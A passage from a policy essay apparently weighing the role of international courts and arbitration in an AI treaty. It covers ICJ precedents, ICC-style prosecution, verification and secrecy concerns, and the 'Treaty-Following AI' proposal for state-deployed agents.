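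In a final judgment, the court could order the state to delete an illegal model and all its copies, though the engineers would still know what they had learned from it. The judges ordered Myanmar to enact laws giving full effect to the Genocide Convention and to investigate suspects. Similar orders would suit AI cases, where the offender may be a private company that the state failed to control.

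The court could also award compensation, but it would be difficult to set an amount for an illegal run that harmed nobody. If there were victims, a state that was not itself injured might be able to claim on their behalf. Human Rights Watch reports that the ICJ found The Gambia entitled to seek reparations on behalf of the Rohingya.

A court would perhaps be most useful after a state had bombed or sabotaged another's data centre. Under the draft, the Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If the attacker were the United States or China, that state would be judging its own attack. The ICJ has reviewed claims of self-defence, including the American claim over its attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It could take months to decide such a case without endangering anyone, provided the attack had already ended.

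### Whether courts belong in an AI treaty

Scher and colleagues leave judges out of their proposal and mention the ICJ only in a note on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They give the decisions to the two leading AI powers because no treaty would work without both and a small council can change the rules quickly.

Councils of governments have a mixed record. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements. The United States and Russia settled their disputes under the START I nuclear treaty through diplomacy and a joint commission that worked by consensus. Russia stopped allowing inspections under a later treaty, New START, and then suspended its participation in 2023. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA inspected the sites and reported Iran to the Security Council, which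 imposed sanctions. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and a secret Soviet programme went undetected until defectors revealed it.

A court would probably not have changed much in these cases, because the problem was either a lack of inspections or a government that no longer wanted the treaty. But a council is badly suited to judging whether a state's research is genuine, because its members are competitors with reason to suspect each other's projects and excuse their own.

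In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, proposes learning instead from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. He points out that private companies do most AI development, whereas arms control treaties mainly bind governments. The ICC steps in only if national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and its members must help it gather evidence. An AI treaty could adopt both rules, so that a company could not escape one country's ban by moving its work to another.

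Pearce concedes that states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI development. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the ICC. He thinks fines like those in the EU's AI Act, which can reach €35 million or more, are more realistic. Prosecution would also make purpose harder to judge. ICC prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually have to prove what the accused intended, while the ICJ could rule against JARPA II without deciding what Japanese officials intended. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could become a crime against humanity.

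*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would obey its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If an official told it to start an unauthorised training run of 10²⁵ operations, it would refuse, so no judge would have to act in time to stop the run.

The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which do most of the training. Other governments would also need to verify that a state was using the compliant version of its agents. An agent asked to approve a "safety research" run would face the same question as the judges in the whaling case, and one state's agents might read the exemption more generously than another's. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore considers special arbitral or judicial bodies to interpret such treaties. They could rule on what an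 exemption means before anyone relied on it, which would avoid much of the delay.

Sceptics doubt that the main powers would let an international court judge their training runs, since neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Finke argues that states are more likely to break a treaty that preserves too little of their sovereignty. In his scenario, states comply mainly to protect their reputations. This could favour courts, since a finding by neutral judges probably damages a state's reputation more than a rival's accusation does.

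Secrecy is the sceptics' other main objection. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states may reject intrusive monitoring because it could expose sensitive information. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons ban partly for this reason. A court case could expose even more, because the other side's lawyers and experts would want to see the training code.

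Arbitration can reduce this risk, because the parties can keep the hearings private and let only neutral experts see the code, on the developer's premises. Under the draft, the technical body's staff would already inspect code and data in much the same way. The United States and China might still refuse to let judges decide whether a run was genuine safety research. They might accept a narrower clause covering only the meaning of the treaty's definitions, or only the use of force against a data centre. Each would have some reason to want a clause on the use of force, since either could be attacked.
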